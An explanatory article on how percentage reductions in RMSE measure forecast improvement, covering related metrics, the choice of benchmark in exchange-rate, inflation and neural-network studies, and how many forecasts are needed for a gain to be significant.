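# Percentage RMSE reductions as a measure of forecast improvement, and the trouble with short test periods

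## What a percentage reduction in RMSE says

Forecasters of inflation, river flow or weather can score a method by comparing its forecasts with what later happened. To show that a new method improves on an old one, they often report a single percentage, such as a 20% reduction in root mean squared error (RMSE) against a benchmark. This percentage is simple to calculate but easy to misread, because several fields use similar-looking formulas that give different numbers for the same forecasts, and because turning two errors into one ratio discards information that a user may need.

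### Errors, origins and windows

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If output grows by 0.5% in a quarter and the forecast was 0.2%, the error is 0.3 percentage points. Meteorologists often subtract the other way round, as the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research does in its online guide *Forecast Verification*. This flips the sign of the average error but makes no difference once the errors are squared. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and the RMSE is its square root. Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling, and taking the root returns the result to the units of the forecast. When the errors average zero, the RMSE is their standard deviation, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*.

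Every forecast has an origin, the last date whose data the forecaster could use, and a horizon, which is how far ahead the forecaster is predicting. A nowcast is a forecast of the current quarter made before the official figure comes out. The test window, which economists also call the out-of-sample period, is the period whose outcomes are used to score the forecasts but not to build the model. Forecasters often run a simulated test, in which they make the forecasts afterwards from past data, as if the outcomes were still unknown.

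An eight-quarter test window can produce two different sets of eight errors. In *Another Look at Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) distinguish between forecasting several horizons from a single origin and forecasting a single horizon from several origins. At the end of 2023, a forecaster can predict all eight quarters of 2024 and 2025 at once, and the resulting RMSE combines errors from short and long horizons. If the forecaster instead moves the origin forward a quarter at a time and always predicts the next quarter, the RMSE covers only one-quarter-ahead forecasts.

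When the forecast origin moves, the forecaster has to choose whether to re-estimate the model's coefficients. Under fixed estimation, the forecaster estimates them only once, before the test window opens. Under expanding estimation, the forecaster re-estimates them at each origin from all the data so far. Rolling estimation also updates them at each origin, but uses a sample of constant length that drops the oldest quarter when a new one is added. With data from the start of 2000, an expanding sample grows from 96 quarters to 97 when the origin moves one quarter past the end of 2023, while a 60-quarter rolling sample stays at 60. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding samples for short series and suggest that rolling samples may help machine-learning models that have no other way to give older data less weight. The same equation will give different errors under each scheme, so a percentage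 reduction in RMSE applies to the model and its estimation scheme together.

### The formula and its relatives

The RMSE reduction is

RMSE reduction = 1 − (RMSE of the model ÷ RMSE of the benchmark),

expressed as a percentage. The benchmark is the reference forecast whose error forms the denominator, and the choice of it can matter as much to the result as the model does. A reduction of zero means that the two did equally well and 100% means perfect forecasts. A model worse than the benchmark gets a negative figure, with no lower limit. Both RMSEs have to cover the same dates. The software package macroforecast, for instance, scores a model only at origins where the model and the benchmark both have a forecast, according to its *Evaluation* guide.

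The percentage reduction in MSE, which omits the square root, is always further from zero than the reduction in RMSE. If the RMSE falls by a fraction r, the MSE falls by 1 − (1 − r)², or 2r − r², which is nearly 2r when r is small. Conversely, an MSE reduction of m corresponds to an RMSE reduction of 1 − √(1 − m).

| RMSE reduction | Relative RMSE | Relative MSE | MSE reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
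| −10% | 1.10 | 1.21 | −21% |
| 1.0% | 0.990 | 0.980 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.950 | 0.903 | 9.8% |
| 10.6% | 0.894 | 0.800 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.640 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 75% |

A "20% improvement" can mean a 20% reduction in RMSE or in MSE, which are quite different achievements. A ratio of 0.80 in a results table is ambiguous in the same way, and macroforecast describes relative MSE, not relative RMSE, as the standard metric in macroeconomic forecasting.

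Other fields have their own names for the MSE reduction. In meteorology, a skill score is a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. A perfect forecast has an MSE of zero, so the MSE skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's MSE to the reference's, which is exactly the MSE reduction. *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error* (Murphy, 1988) defines several such scores, using different versions of climatology (a forecast from long-run averages) as the reference. Hydrologists use a closely related score, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) presents as an MSE skill score with the mean of the observations as the reference. The name "skill score" doesn't identify the formula, because the COMET Program's *Forecast Skill* (2008), a training page for weather forecasters, lists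 a version based on the RMSE. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) divides the MSE of five-day weather forecasts by that of climatology and converts the ratio to a bounded score, on which a forecast worse than climatology scores below 0.5 instead of below zero.

In finance, the proportional reduction in MSE relative to a forecast of the historical average return is usually called the out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, compute it as one minus the ratio of the model's sum of squared errors to that of the historical average, which uses only returns up to the month before the forecast. It is often negative, unlike the in-sample R² of a least-squares regression with an intercept, which cannot be.

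Theil's U can mean either of two ratios, which the economist Henri Theil proposed in 1958 and 1966 (Signorell, in the software documentation *Theil's U Index of Inequality*). The later one, U2, divides the model's RMSE by that of a random walk, which forecasts that the latest value will continue (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992, *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*). A U2 of 0.80 therefore means that the model's RMSE is 20% lower than that of the no-change forecast. The earlier one, U1, divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean square of the forecasts and that of the outcomes, so it does not compare the model with a benchmark. The *@theil* function in the econometrics program EViews returns U1.

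U1 can rank a less accurate forecast above a more accurate one. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* gives an example using a series that alternates between −1 and 1. One forecaster predicts zero in every period but the last and has an MSE of 0.98. Another predicts three times the true value each time and has an MSE of 4. U2 ranks the first forecaster as better, with 0.50 against 1.00, but U1 ranks the second as better, with 0.50 against 0.96, because large forecasts increase U1's denominator.

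Scaled errors have a different denominator from relative measures. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed, divides the model's mean absolute error by the mean absolute error of one-step no-change forecasts in the estimation sample. A MASE of 0.9 is therefore not a 10% gain over any benchmark in the test window. The denominator comes from earlier years, which may have been easier or harder to forecast. It also uses one-step errors even when the model forecasts four steps ahead, so longer-range forecasts can score well above 1 without being bad. The M5 competition, a large contest in forecasting retail sales, used a version based on squared errors, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE). When two models are compared on the same series, the scale cancels and the ratio of their RMSSEs equals the ratio of their RMSEs.

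### Eight quarters worked through

In this example, a benchmark and a model each forecast quarterly growth one quarter ahead for two years. Errors are in percentage points. The last column is the loss differential, which is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's. It is positive in quarters where the model did better.

| Quarter | Benchmark error | Model error | Benchmark squared | Model squared | Loss differential |
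|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Sum | | | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Dividing the sums by eight gives MSEs of 0.085 and 0.065, a fall of 23.5%. The RMSEs are 0.292 and 0.255, a fall of 12.6%. The mean absolute error goes from 0.275 to 0.250, a fall of 9.1%. The model did better in four quarters, worse in two and the same in the other two.

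All of these figures are correct. The RMSE falls by more than the mean absolute error because the model's errors are both smaller and more even in size. The MSE equals the square of the mean absolute error plus the variance of the absolute errors. Here, about two thirds of the drop in MSE comes from the lower mean absolute error, and one third from eliminating the variation in the size of the benchmark's errors, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.4.

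### Squares and absolute values

An error of 0.4 counts four times as much as an error of 0.2 in the MSE and twice as much in the mean absolute error. In a ten-day temperature example in *Forecast Verification*, the worst miss, 6 degrees, makes up 21% of the total absolute error and 36% of the total squared error. A method that avoids occasional large misses can therefore have a lower RMSE even if its errors are larger on most days.

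Suppose a rival to the model above misses by 0.1 in seven of the eight quarters and by 0.8 in the other. Its mean absolute error is 0.188, by far the lowest of the three and 32% below the benchmark's, but its RMSE is 0.298, 2% above the benchmark's. Someone who budgets quarter by quarter might prefer the rival, unless a miss of 0.8 would bankrupt them.

A method can have a higher RMSE but a lower mean absolute error even when its large misses are not blunders. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy*, compare a method whose errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) with one whose errors are normal with variance 2.5. The heavy-tailed method has a 10% higher RMSE, but its expected absolute error is 13% lower, at about 1.10 against 1.26.

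RMSE and mean absolute error favour different forecasts, even when the forecaster's beliefs are the same. Expected squared error is smallest when the forecaster states the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error is smallest when the forecaster states the median. Imagine an economy that grows by 0.5% in nine quarters out of ten and shrinks by 2% in the tenth, with no warning. The median outcome is 0.5 and the mean is 0.25. A forecaster who always says 0.25 is wrong every time, yet has an RMSE 5% below that of a forecaster who always says 0.5, and a mean absolute error 80% above it. This is one reason *Forecast Verification* warns that the RMSE may encourage conservative forecasting. For the same reason, a comparison can be unfair if one model was built to minimise absolute errors and its competitor to minimise squared ones, a fault that Hewamalage and colleagues report finding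 in machine-learning papers.

Hewamalage and colleagues cite an empirical comparison by Koutsandreas and co-authors in which, with large samples, the same methods were consistently best on a wide range of measures. But in a sample as small as eight quarters, a single miss can decide the ranking.

### Averaging over series and horizons

Forecasters usually test a model on more than one series or horizon, so a headline percentage is often an average, and its size can depend heavily on the averaging method. Suppose a model halves the RMSE one quarter ahead, from 0.2 to 0.1, and leaves it unchanged at 1.0 four quarters ahead, with equally many forecasts at both horizons. The average of the two reductions is 25%. Pooling the squared errors across horizons before computing the RMSEs gives a reduction of 1.5%. The geometric mean of the two RMSE ratios, 0.5 and 1, is 0.71, a reduction of 29%.

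Pooling gives such a small number because a pooled MSE reduction is a weighted average of the separate MSE reductions, with weights proportional to the benchmark's total squared error in each group. Here the four-quarter forecasts get 96% of the weight. This weighting is sensible if a percentage point of error matters equally in every group. Pooling makes no sense across series in different units, because converting one from dollars to yen would change the result.

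Averaging the percentages removes the units but introduces an asymmetry. Davydenko and Fildes give an example in which a method has half the benchmark's mean absolute error on one series and twice the benchmark's on another. The arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 1.25. If the method and benchmark swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the mean is still 1.25, so each appears 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so they recommend it for averaging ratios.

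Short test windows make the asymmetry worse. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the Skill Score Form of Forecast Performance Metrics*, considers two equally good forecasting systems whose errors are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The expected MSE reduction over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), not zero, because the ratio of their MSEs can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. This is −2% for N = 100 and −33% for N = 8. Averaging the reductions from hundreds of eight-quarter series would still give about −33%. Real forecasts of the same quarter tend to miss in the same direction, which shrinks the distortion, but I don't expect it to vanish.

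The same problem can arise within a single series. In the eight-quarter example, averaging the quarter-by-quarter ratios of absolute errors gives 1.04, so the model looks 4% worse than the benchmark even though its MSE is 23.5% lower. The main reason is the last quarter, when the model missed by 0.2 and the benchmark by 0.1.

Differences of this kind also occur in real data. Davydenko and Fildes studied a European maker of household products whose managers adjusted statistical sales forecasts for 412 products. Upward adjustments cut the mean absolute error by 4% as measured by the geometric mean of the ratios. But MASE, which in their setting amounts to an arithmetic mean of such ratios, was 0.97 both before and after these adjustments.

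Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the geometric mean can also mislead, because one series with almost no error pulls the whole product towards zero and can make a model look excellent overall even if it did poorly on nearly all the others. The arithmetic mean is sometimes appropriate. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) shows that the plain average of Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies over many series is a skill score for a loss that divides each series' squared errors by that series' own variation around its mean. That average has a clear meaning if the user wants every series to count on that scale.

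### What the percentage leaves out

A percentage reduction in RMSE has no units, so it doesn't show how large the improvement is in absolute terms. A fall from 5 points to 4 and a fall from 0.05 to 0.04 are both 20% reductions. In the eight-quarter example, the 12.6% reduction is 0.037 percentage points of growth, which is less than the error that rounding to one decimal place can introduce in a published growth rate. Wheatcroft notes that the difference between two scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in skill, but the ratio is not. The verification standard for long-range forecasts on the website of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, is to report the skill score along with the MSE of the forecasts, the MSE of climatology, the number of forecasts and estimates of significance.

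A percentage reduction in RMSE also doesn't show how much errors matter to the user. Campbell and Thompson find that, with sensible restrictions on the regressions, several variables predict annual stock returns with an out-of-sample R² of at least 2%. An R² of 2% is an RMSE reduction of about 1%, and they argue that even very small R² values can bring investors large improvements in portfolio performance. Conversely, a more accurate forecast may not be more useful. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work on the M5 data in which simple methods could beat sophisticated ones when the aim was to manage inventory. *Forecast Verification* gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use.

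Finally, the percentage comes without a margin of error. In the example, a standard test would not distinguish the gain from chance, and omitting a single quarter changes the RMSE reduction from 12.6% to 9.1% (without the third quarter) or 18.0% (without the fifth).

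## How the choice of benchmark sets the size of the gain

A model's percentage RMSE reduction rises when its own errors shrink or when the researcher picks a benchmark with larger errors. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a review of work on US inflation, Stock and Watson (2008) warn that apparent success can come from "a large denominator, not a small numerator". To interpret a percentage, a reader needs to know what the benchmark was and how hard it was to beat on that series in those years.

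### The usual benchmarks

| Benchmark | Its forecast | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No change (random walk, "naive") | The latest value | Some of the movement away from the latest value is predictable |
| Historical mean | The average of past values | Some departures from the average are predictable |
| Seasonal naive | The value from the same season, week or hour last time round | The model does more than repeat the seasonal pattern |
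| Autoregression | A weighted sum of recent values, with estimated weights | Extra variables or a more flexible form add to what the series' own past offers |
| Previous operational model | Whatever the organisation uses now | Switching would have reduced errors |
| Professional or staff forecasts | A survey average, or an institution's own forecast | The model improves on people with judgement and wide information |

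"No change" is ambiguous when the series is a growth rate. For a share index or an exchange rate, it usually means that the level stays the same, so forecast growth is zero. A random walk with drift adds the average past growth to the level, so it is the historical-mean benchmark for the growth rate.

Persistence decides which of the two simplest benchmarks is harder to beat. Suppose that a series varies around a fixed mean, that successive values have a correlation of ρ, and that the best forecast is the mean plus ρ times the latest deviation from it. As a fraction of the series' variance, the MSE is 1 for the mean, 2(1 − ρ) for no change and 1 − ρ² for the best forecast. The best forecast then earns these reductions:

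| ρ | RMSE reduction against the mean | RMSE reduction against no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 2.5% |

No one could forecast any of these series better, yet the reported gain runs from almost nothing to more than half.

### One model, several percentages

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, describes how Guerard and Thomakos forecast the quarterly growth of the Dow Jones Industrial Average over the 96 quarters from 1975 to 1998. Their model adjusts each forecast using the previous quarter's error, and they re-estimated it each quarter on the latest 64 quarters. Its MSE was 8% below that of a constant-growth forecast and 16% below that of a no-change forecast. These correspond to RMSE reductions of about 4% and 8%.

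Ashley's figures also show roughly where the difference comes from. He gives the share of each MSE that consists of squared bias, the square of the average error: 11.4% for no change, 3.3% for constant growth and 0.6% for the model. If the no-change MSE is scaled to 100, the constant-growth forecast's is about 91 and the model's is 84. Without the bias, they are about 89 for no change, 88 for constant growth and 83 for the model. About two thirds of the model's gain over no change therefore comes from removing bias. The no-change forecast was biased because it ignored the rise in share prices over the period, but knowing that shares tend to rise doesn't require a time-series model. The benchmark also affected the significance of the result. On the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard test of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.06 against no change and 0.22 against constant growth.

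The gap can be far wider. Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026), in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, predicted the hourly US-Canadian dollar rate from market data and central-bank news. One hour ahead, their best model had an R² of 0.915, equivalent to an RMSE 71% below that of a forecast equal to the average rate in the test data. But its RMSE was more than eight times that of a no-change forecast, a comparison that R² does not measure. At 24 hours it was still 2.6 times as large. The researchers filled weekend hours with the last available rate, which gives the no-change forecast some perfect scores, but far too few to explain an eightfold gap. They state that no model beat the no-change forecast on the level of the rate, and their main aim was to learn which news signals carry information.

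### Exchange rates

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) is the classic demonstration that a no-change forecast is hard to beat. Meese and Rogoff studied the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted basket, using monthly data from March 1973, when the floating-rate period began, to June 1981. Starting in November 1976, they re-estimated every model each month and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead.

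The models Meese and Rogoff tested included several autoregressions and three structural models, which explain exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and, in one case, trade balances. They gave the structural models a large advantage by using the actual later values of these variables, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Even so, no estimated model in the main comparison had a lower RMSE at any horizon than a forecast of no change. In a variant that used price levels in place of money supplies, the structural models' RMSEs were 0–25% above that of the no-change forecast at one month and 9–48% above it at twelve. Some of the many other specifications beat the no-change forecast for a particular currency and horizon, but none did so consistently.

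The no-change forecast was inaccurate, with an RMSE of about 18% for the yen at twelve months, but the other forecasts were worse. One reason Meese and Rogoff offer is that fixing a coefficient at a roughly correct value often gives better forecasts than estimating it, because the estimate has sampling error.

Their follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), found that the structural models did "somewhat less badly" in a later period. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) still treats the random walk without drift as the toughest benchmark to beat, citing a 2013 survey by Rossi.

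In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) forecast the monthly US-Canadian dollar rate over the 18 months to May 2026. Their tree-based methods were about as accurate as a no-change (random walk) forecast, while a linear regression beat it on squared errors with a p-value of 0.007. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that a random forest had the lowest average percentage error of all models except the random walk, which would make the regression less accurate than the random walk on that measure.

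The larger difficulty is that their series consists of monthly averages. Meese and Rogoff had warned that averaging a random walk makes successive changes in the averages correlated. With 21 trading days in a month, the correlation is about 0.25, so a regression on past averages can beat a forecast of "the same as last month's average" by about 3% in RMSE even if changes in the daily rate are unpredictable. Using the previous month's last daily rate as the forecast would lower RMSE by about 27% against the same benchmark. Anyone in the market could have made that forecast, so it is the natural no-change benchmark for this series.

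### Inflation

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, similarly challenged the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low. Their benchmark forecast was that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. Lansing (2002), in *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?*, describes the basic Phillips curve forecast compared with this benchmark. This forecast comes from a regression of the four-quarter change in inflation on the unemployment rate, which is re-estimated each quarter with the latest data and used to forecast the next four quarters.

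Atkeson and Ohanian tested 264 specifications, varying the inflation index, the measure of economic activity and the number of lags. According to Stock and Watson, the ratio of the Phillips curve's RMSE to the benchmark's over 1984–1999 ranged from 0.99 to 1.94. The best specification reduced RMSE by 1%, and the worst almost doubled it. Federal Reserve staff had far more information, but their forecasts did no better than the benchmark either. Lansing calls the staff forecasts and the benchmark essentially identical in accuracy for 1984–1996, while Stock and Watson say the staff did worse.

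Earlier researchers had mostly compared Phillips curves with an autoregression. In 1984–1999 the unemployment-based forecast was about as accurate as the autoregression, but the four-quarter no-change forecast was clearly more accurate than both, so using it as the benchmark made the Phillips curve look worse.

Lansing reports, however, that Fisher, Liu and Zhou found the Phillips curve more accurate in 1977–1984, and consistently more accurate when they forecast two years ahead instead of one. For 1993–2000, which forecast was more accurate depended on the price index they used. Stock and Watson therefore prefer a different univariate benchmark, which splits inflation into a trend and temporary noise and lets the size of each vary over time. For consumer prices in 2001–2007, the autoregression's error was typically more than 1.3 times that of this benchmark. A new model that only matched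 the better benchmark could have shown a reduction of 23% or more against the autoregression.

Inoue and Kilian, using a single index built from many economic series, reported a 20% RMSE reduction at a twelve-month horizon for 1983–2003. Stock and Watson attribute much of this reduction to the autoregressive benchmark and the inclusion of 1983. Other gains remained when the benchmark changed. Gavin and Kliesen's forecasts, which also drew on many series, had an RMSE 5–12% lower than both an autoregression and a no-change forecast over 1983–2007. Ang, Bekaert and Wei found that surveys of forecasters nearly always beat even the best univariate model over 1985–2002.

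A machine-learning study of Canadian inflation shows why the simplest benchmarks are still worth including. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) tested XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on data from September 2020 to April 2026. Six months ahead, its RMSE was 27% below that of ARIMA, a standard univariate model, and 40% below that of a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts inflation and unemployment jointly. At twelve months, the reductions were 72% and 77%. At one month, XGBoost's RMSE was 89% above ARIMA's.

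Agyekum includes neither a no-change forecast nor a constant one, but his summary statistics limit how large a constant forecast's error could have been. Over the full 172 months, inflation averaged 2.29% with a standard deviation of 1.61. Even if every departure from the Bank of Canada's 2% target had fallen within the 45 months of the twelve-month test, always forecasting 2% would have given an RMSE of 3.19, and the actual figure must have been lower. ARIMA's RMSE was 3.32 and the VAR's was 4.06. XGBoost's 0.94 may well be a good result, but the 72% reduction is relative to ARIMA, which a constant forecast of the publicly announced target would have beaten.

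### How a benchmark gets weakened

Some papers omit the obvious benchmark. Hewamalage and colleagues examined Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting whose developers had tested it on daily exchange rates without comparing it with a no-change forecast. Its published MSE was 2.5 times that of no change at 96 days and 1.8 times at 720 days. Another network, FiLM, had a published MSE of 0.727 at 720 days against 0.817 for no change, an RMSE reduction of about 6%, but Hewamalage and colleagues got MSEs between 1.10 and 1.49 in five reruns. They list eight more papers that used the same data without the comparison. Copying an earlier paper's set-up makes results comparable, but it can also mean leaving out the same benchmark.

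A benchmark can also leave out an obvious pattern in the series. Informer, a neural network whose paper won an award at a leading AI conference in 2021, forecast hourly electricity data with strong daily cycles. Its developers compared it with an ARIMA model that had no seasonal terms. Informer's RMSE was 36% lower when forecasting the temperatures of electrical transformers 720 hours ahead. When Hewamalage and colleagues added daily and yearly cycles to the ARIMA model, Informer's RMSE was 39% higher than the benchmark's. For electricity consumption, the same change took Informer's RMSE from 35% below the benchmark's to 16% above it.

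The size of the gain also depends on whether the benchmark is updated during the test. In another of their examples, a monthly series with a yearly pattern, exponential smoothing had an RMSE of 29.93. A no-change forecast fixed at the start of the test had an RMSE of 37.10, and one updated to the latest value each month had an RMSE of 31.23. Exponential smoothing therefore reduced RMSE by 19% against the fixed forecast and 4% against the updated one. The fixed forecast is a fair benchmark for a model that also forecasts the whole period from a single origin, but not for a model that receives each new month's figure.

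At long horizons, a similar mismatch arises when direct forecasts are compared with iterated ones. A direct forecast comes from a model trained for that particular horizon, while an iterated one feeds one-step forecasts back into the model, so errors build up. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work by Zeng and co-authors, who traced most of the reported advantage of transformer networks to comparing their direct forecasts with iterated forecasts from older methods. In that work, simple linear models that forecast directly beat all the transformers considered.

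Using older data for the benchmark has a similar effect. For a random walk, the MSE of a no-change forecast grows in proportion to the time between the last observation and the date being forecast. In a one-quarter-ahead test, a benchmark that is a quarter out of date therefore has twice the MSE it should have, and a model that only repeats the latest figure would show an RMSE reduction of 29%. Four quarters ahead, the same delay produces a reduction of 11%. If a real forecaster would also have the model's newer data, the gain is genuine, but it comes from the data rather than the method.

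Poor tuning is harder to spot, because the benchmark is still a standard model. In Agyekum's study, eleven lags was best for the VAR by one statistical criterion, and one lag was best by two others. He used eleven, and warns that this risks overfitting a short sample. The VAR was the less accurate of his two traditional models at every horizon, so his headline percentage reduction would have been larger at every horizon if he had measured it against the VAR.

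The last weakness concerns forecast dates and can arise by accident. macroforecast's *Replicating Goulet Coulombe et al. (2021)* describes an attempt to reproduce a large comparison of US economic forecasts over 1980–2017. Some models needed a data series that begins in 1992. The software scored all models on the dates they had in common, so it cut every model's test to 1992–2017 without warning. The package now scores each model separately against the benchmark, which restores the full period for most models, but two percentages in the same column may then cover different years.

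### A common yardstick or the best rival

A simple benchmark makes studies comparable. A no-change forecast has no coefficients to estimate and no lag length to choose, so two researchers with the same data and dates will get the same denominator. More elaborate benchmarks are harder to reproduce. In the macroforecast replication, even a plain autoregression diverged from the published results at longer horizons. Results are difficult to pool without a common benchmark. Stock and Watson make this complaint about a meta-analysis by Eickmeier and Ziegler, which drew on 19,819 relative RMSEs for inflation from studies with different denominators.

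The best available alternative is a useful benchmark because it matches the choice a forecast user has to make. A central bank that already has a good inflation model learns little from a 20% gain over a forecast it would never use. But which forecasts belong in the comparison depends on its purpose. Stock and Watson left surveys out of theirs, although they knew surveys were accurate, because they wanted to improve forecasting models rather than leave the forecasting to others.

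The benchmark must also be one that a forecaster could have chosen at the time. Diron and Mojon found that a constant forecast of 2% beat both a no-change forecast and an autoregression for US core inflation eight quarters ahead over 1995–2007. But the United States had no explicit target then, and Diron and Mojon chose the 2% figure afterwards. Canada's 2% target was public throughout Agyekum's test, so it is a legitimate benchmark there.

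Researchers can report both a simple benchmark and a strong one with little extra work. The tables that the macroforecast developers set out to replicate give the main benchmark's RMSE in its original units and express the other models' RMSEs, including an autoregression's, as ratios to it. Readers can switch to another benchmark by dividing a model's ratio by that benchmark's ratio. If a model's ratio is 0.95 and the autoregression's is 1.05, the model's RMSE is 9.5% lower than the autoregression's, provided that both ratios cover the same dates.

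## How many forecasts it takes to establish a gain

Even against a well-chosen benchmark, a percentage RMSE reduction depends on which periods the test covers, because both methods would have made different errors in a different two years. The published figure is therefore an estimate of the reduction over a very long run of similar periods. Its sampling error depends mainly on the number of forecasts in the test and how strongly the two methods' errors are correlated.

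### The sampling error of an error ratio

Suppose both methods' errors are normal with mean zero and uncorrelated from one period to the next. If a method's true MSE is σ², its squared errors have a variance of 2σ⁴, so an MSE computed from T forecasts has a standard error of √(2/T) times its true value. A small fractional error in a number is about equal to the error in its logarithm, so the log of each MSE has a variance of about 2/T.

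The two MSEs come from the same periods, so their sampling errors are related. If the error correlation, the correlation between the two methods' errors, is ρ, then the correlation between their squared errors is ρ², and the two log MSEs have a covariance of about 2ρ²/T. The log of the MSE ratio is the difference between the two log MSEs. Its variance is 2/T + 2/T − 4ρ²/T, so

standard error of log(MSE ratio) ≈ 2√((1 − ρ²)/T).

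The log of the RMSE ratio is half as large, and so is its standard error, √((1 − ρ²)/T).

In the earlier example of eight quarterly growth forecasts, the model reduced RMSE by 12.6% and the error correlation was 0.96. The standard error of the log RMSE ratio is then about 0.10. An approximate 95% range for the true change in RMSE runs from a 28% reduction to a 6.5% increase.

That range would be much wider if the errors were less correlated. Much of what makes growth hard to forecast affects every forecaster alike. A strike that neither method predicted, for example, adds a similar amount to both sums of squared errors and barely changes their ratio. The uncertainty comes from the part of the errors that the two methods don't share. The number of forecasts needed for a given precision is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' errors. This factor is 0.75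 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9, so about four times as many forecasts are needed at the lower correlation.

The correlation between the two models' errors is itself an estimate, and when it is close to 1, a small change in it can greatly change the reduction needed for significance. Ashley discusses two models of the US wheat market, one using Kansas City prices and the other Chicago prices, over the 16 quarters of 1996–1999. The Kansas City model had a 19% lower MSE in forecasting domestic consumption, and the error correlation was 0.99. At that correlation, a 12% reduction would have been significant at the 5% level. But both models had missed badly in the same quarter. Leaving out that quarter raised the threshold to 21% and lowered the measured reduction to 15%, so the gain was no longer significant. The new threshold implies a correlation of about 0.97, and the drop from 0.99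 triples 1 − ρ².

### Thresholds for significance

Ashley used simulation to find how large an MSE ratio has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. He generated pairs of artificial error series with equal true variances, choosing the correlation between the two series and the serial correlation within each. For every pair he computed the ratio of the two sample variances, which equals the MSE ratio if the forecasts are unbiased. He repeated this a million times for each choice of correlations and recorded the ratio that only 5% of the pairs exceeded.

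The table gives his critical ratios, benchmark over model, for normal errors without serial correlation. The brackets show the RMSE reduction each ratio implies.

| Forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.18 (44%) | 2.77 (40%) | 1.69 (23%) |
| 20 | 2.16 (32%) | 1.96 (29%) | 1.41 (16%) |
| 40 | 1.70 (23%) | 1.59 (21%) | 1.27 (11%) |
| 80 | 1.45 (17%) | 1.38 (15%) | 1.18 (8%) |
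| 160 | 1.29 (12%) | 1.25 (11%) | 1.12 (5.5%) |

The approximate formula is close to these values for about 40 or more forecasts. For smaller samples, it gives a critical ratio that is too low. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, for example, it gives 2.46 instead of 2.77.

Ashley's ratio of 1.45 for 80 forecasts with uncorrelated errors means that the benchmark's error variance is 45% above the model's. Measured against the benchmark, as reductions usually are, this is a reduction of 31% in MSE and 17% in RMSE, not the 45% reduction in error variance that Ashley describes in the text.

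This affects his best-known conclusion, that a 20% reduction in MSE typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant. A 20% reduction is a ratio of 1.25, which in his table needs 160 forecasts at an error correlation of 0.5 but only about 45 at 0.9. The correct reading also fits his stock-price example better. For 96 quarters and an error correlation of 0.83, he calculated a critical ratio of 1.21, which is a 17% reduction in MSE, though he states 21%. The 16% reduction against the no-change forecast is just short of 17%, which is consistent with its p-value of 0.06.

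Under the same assumptions, with two years of quarterly data (eight forecasts), an RMSE reduction must be at least about 27% to be significant if the error correlation is 0.9, and about 44% if it is 0.5. With two years of monthly data (24 one-month-ahead forecasts), the thresholds are about 14% and 26%. Gavin and Kliesen found RMSE reductions of 5–12% for US inflation over a test period of 25 years. Over eight quarterly forecasts, a 12% reduction would be significant only if the error correlation were above 0.98.

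### Serial correlation and overlapping forecasts

When successive forecast errors resemble each other, as they often do, each new one adds less information. In Ashley's simulations where the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, increasing the serial correlation within each set from zero to 0.9 raised the critical ratio for 160 forecasts from 1.12 to 1.40. That is almost the same ratio as for 20 forecasts without serial correlation.

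The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would estimate the MSE as precisely as the actual forecasts do. If successive errors have a correlation of φ, and the correlation fades geometrically at longer gaps, the effective sample size of T forecasts is about T(1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²). This is 60% of T when φ is 0.5 and about 10% when φ is 0.9.

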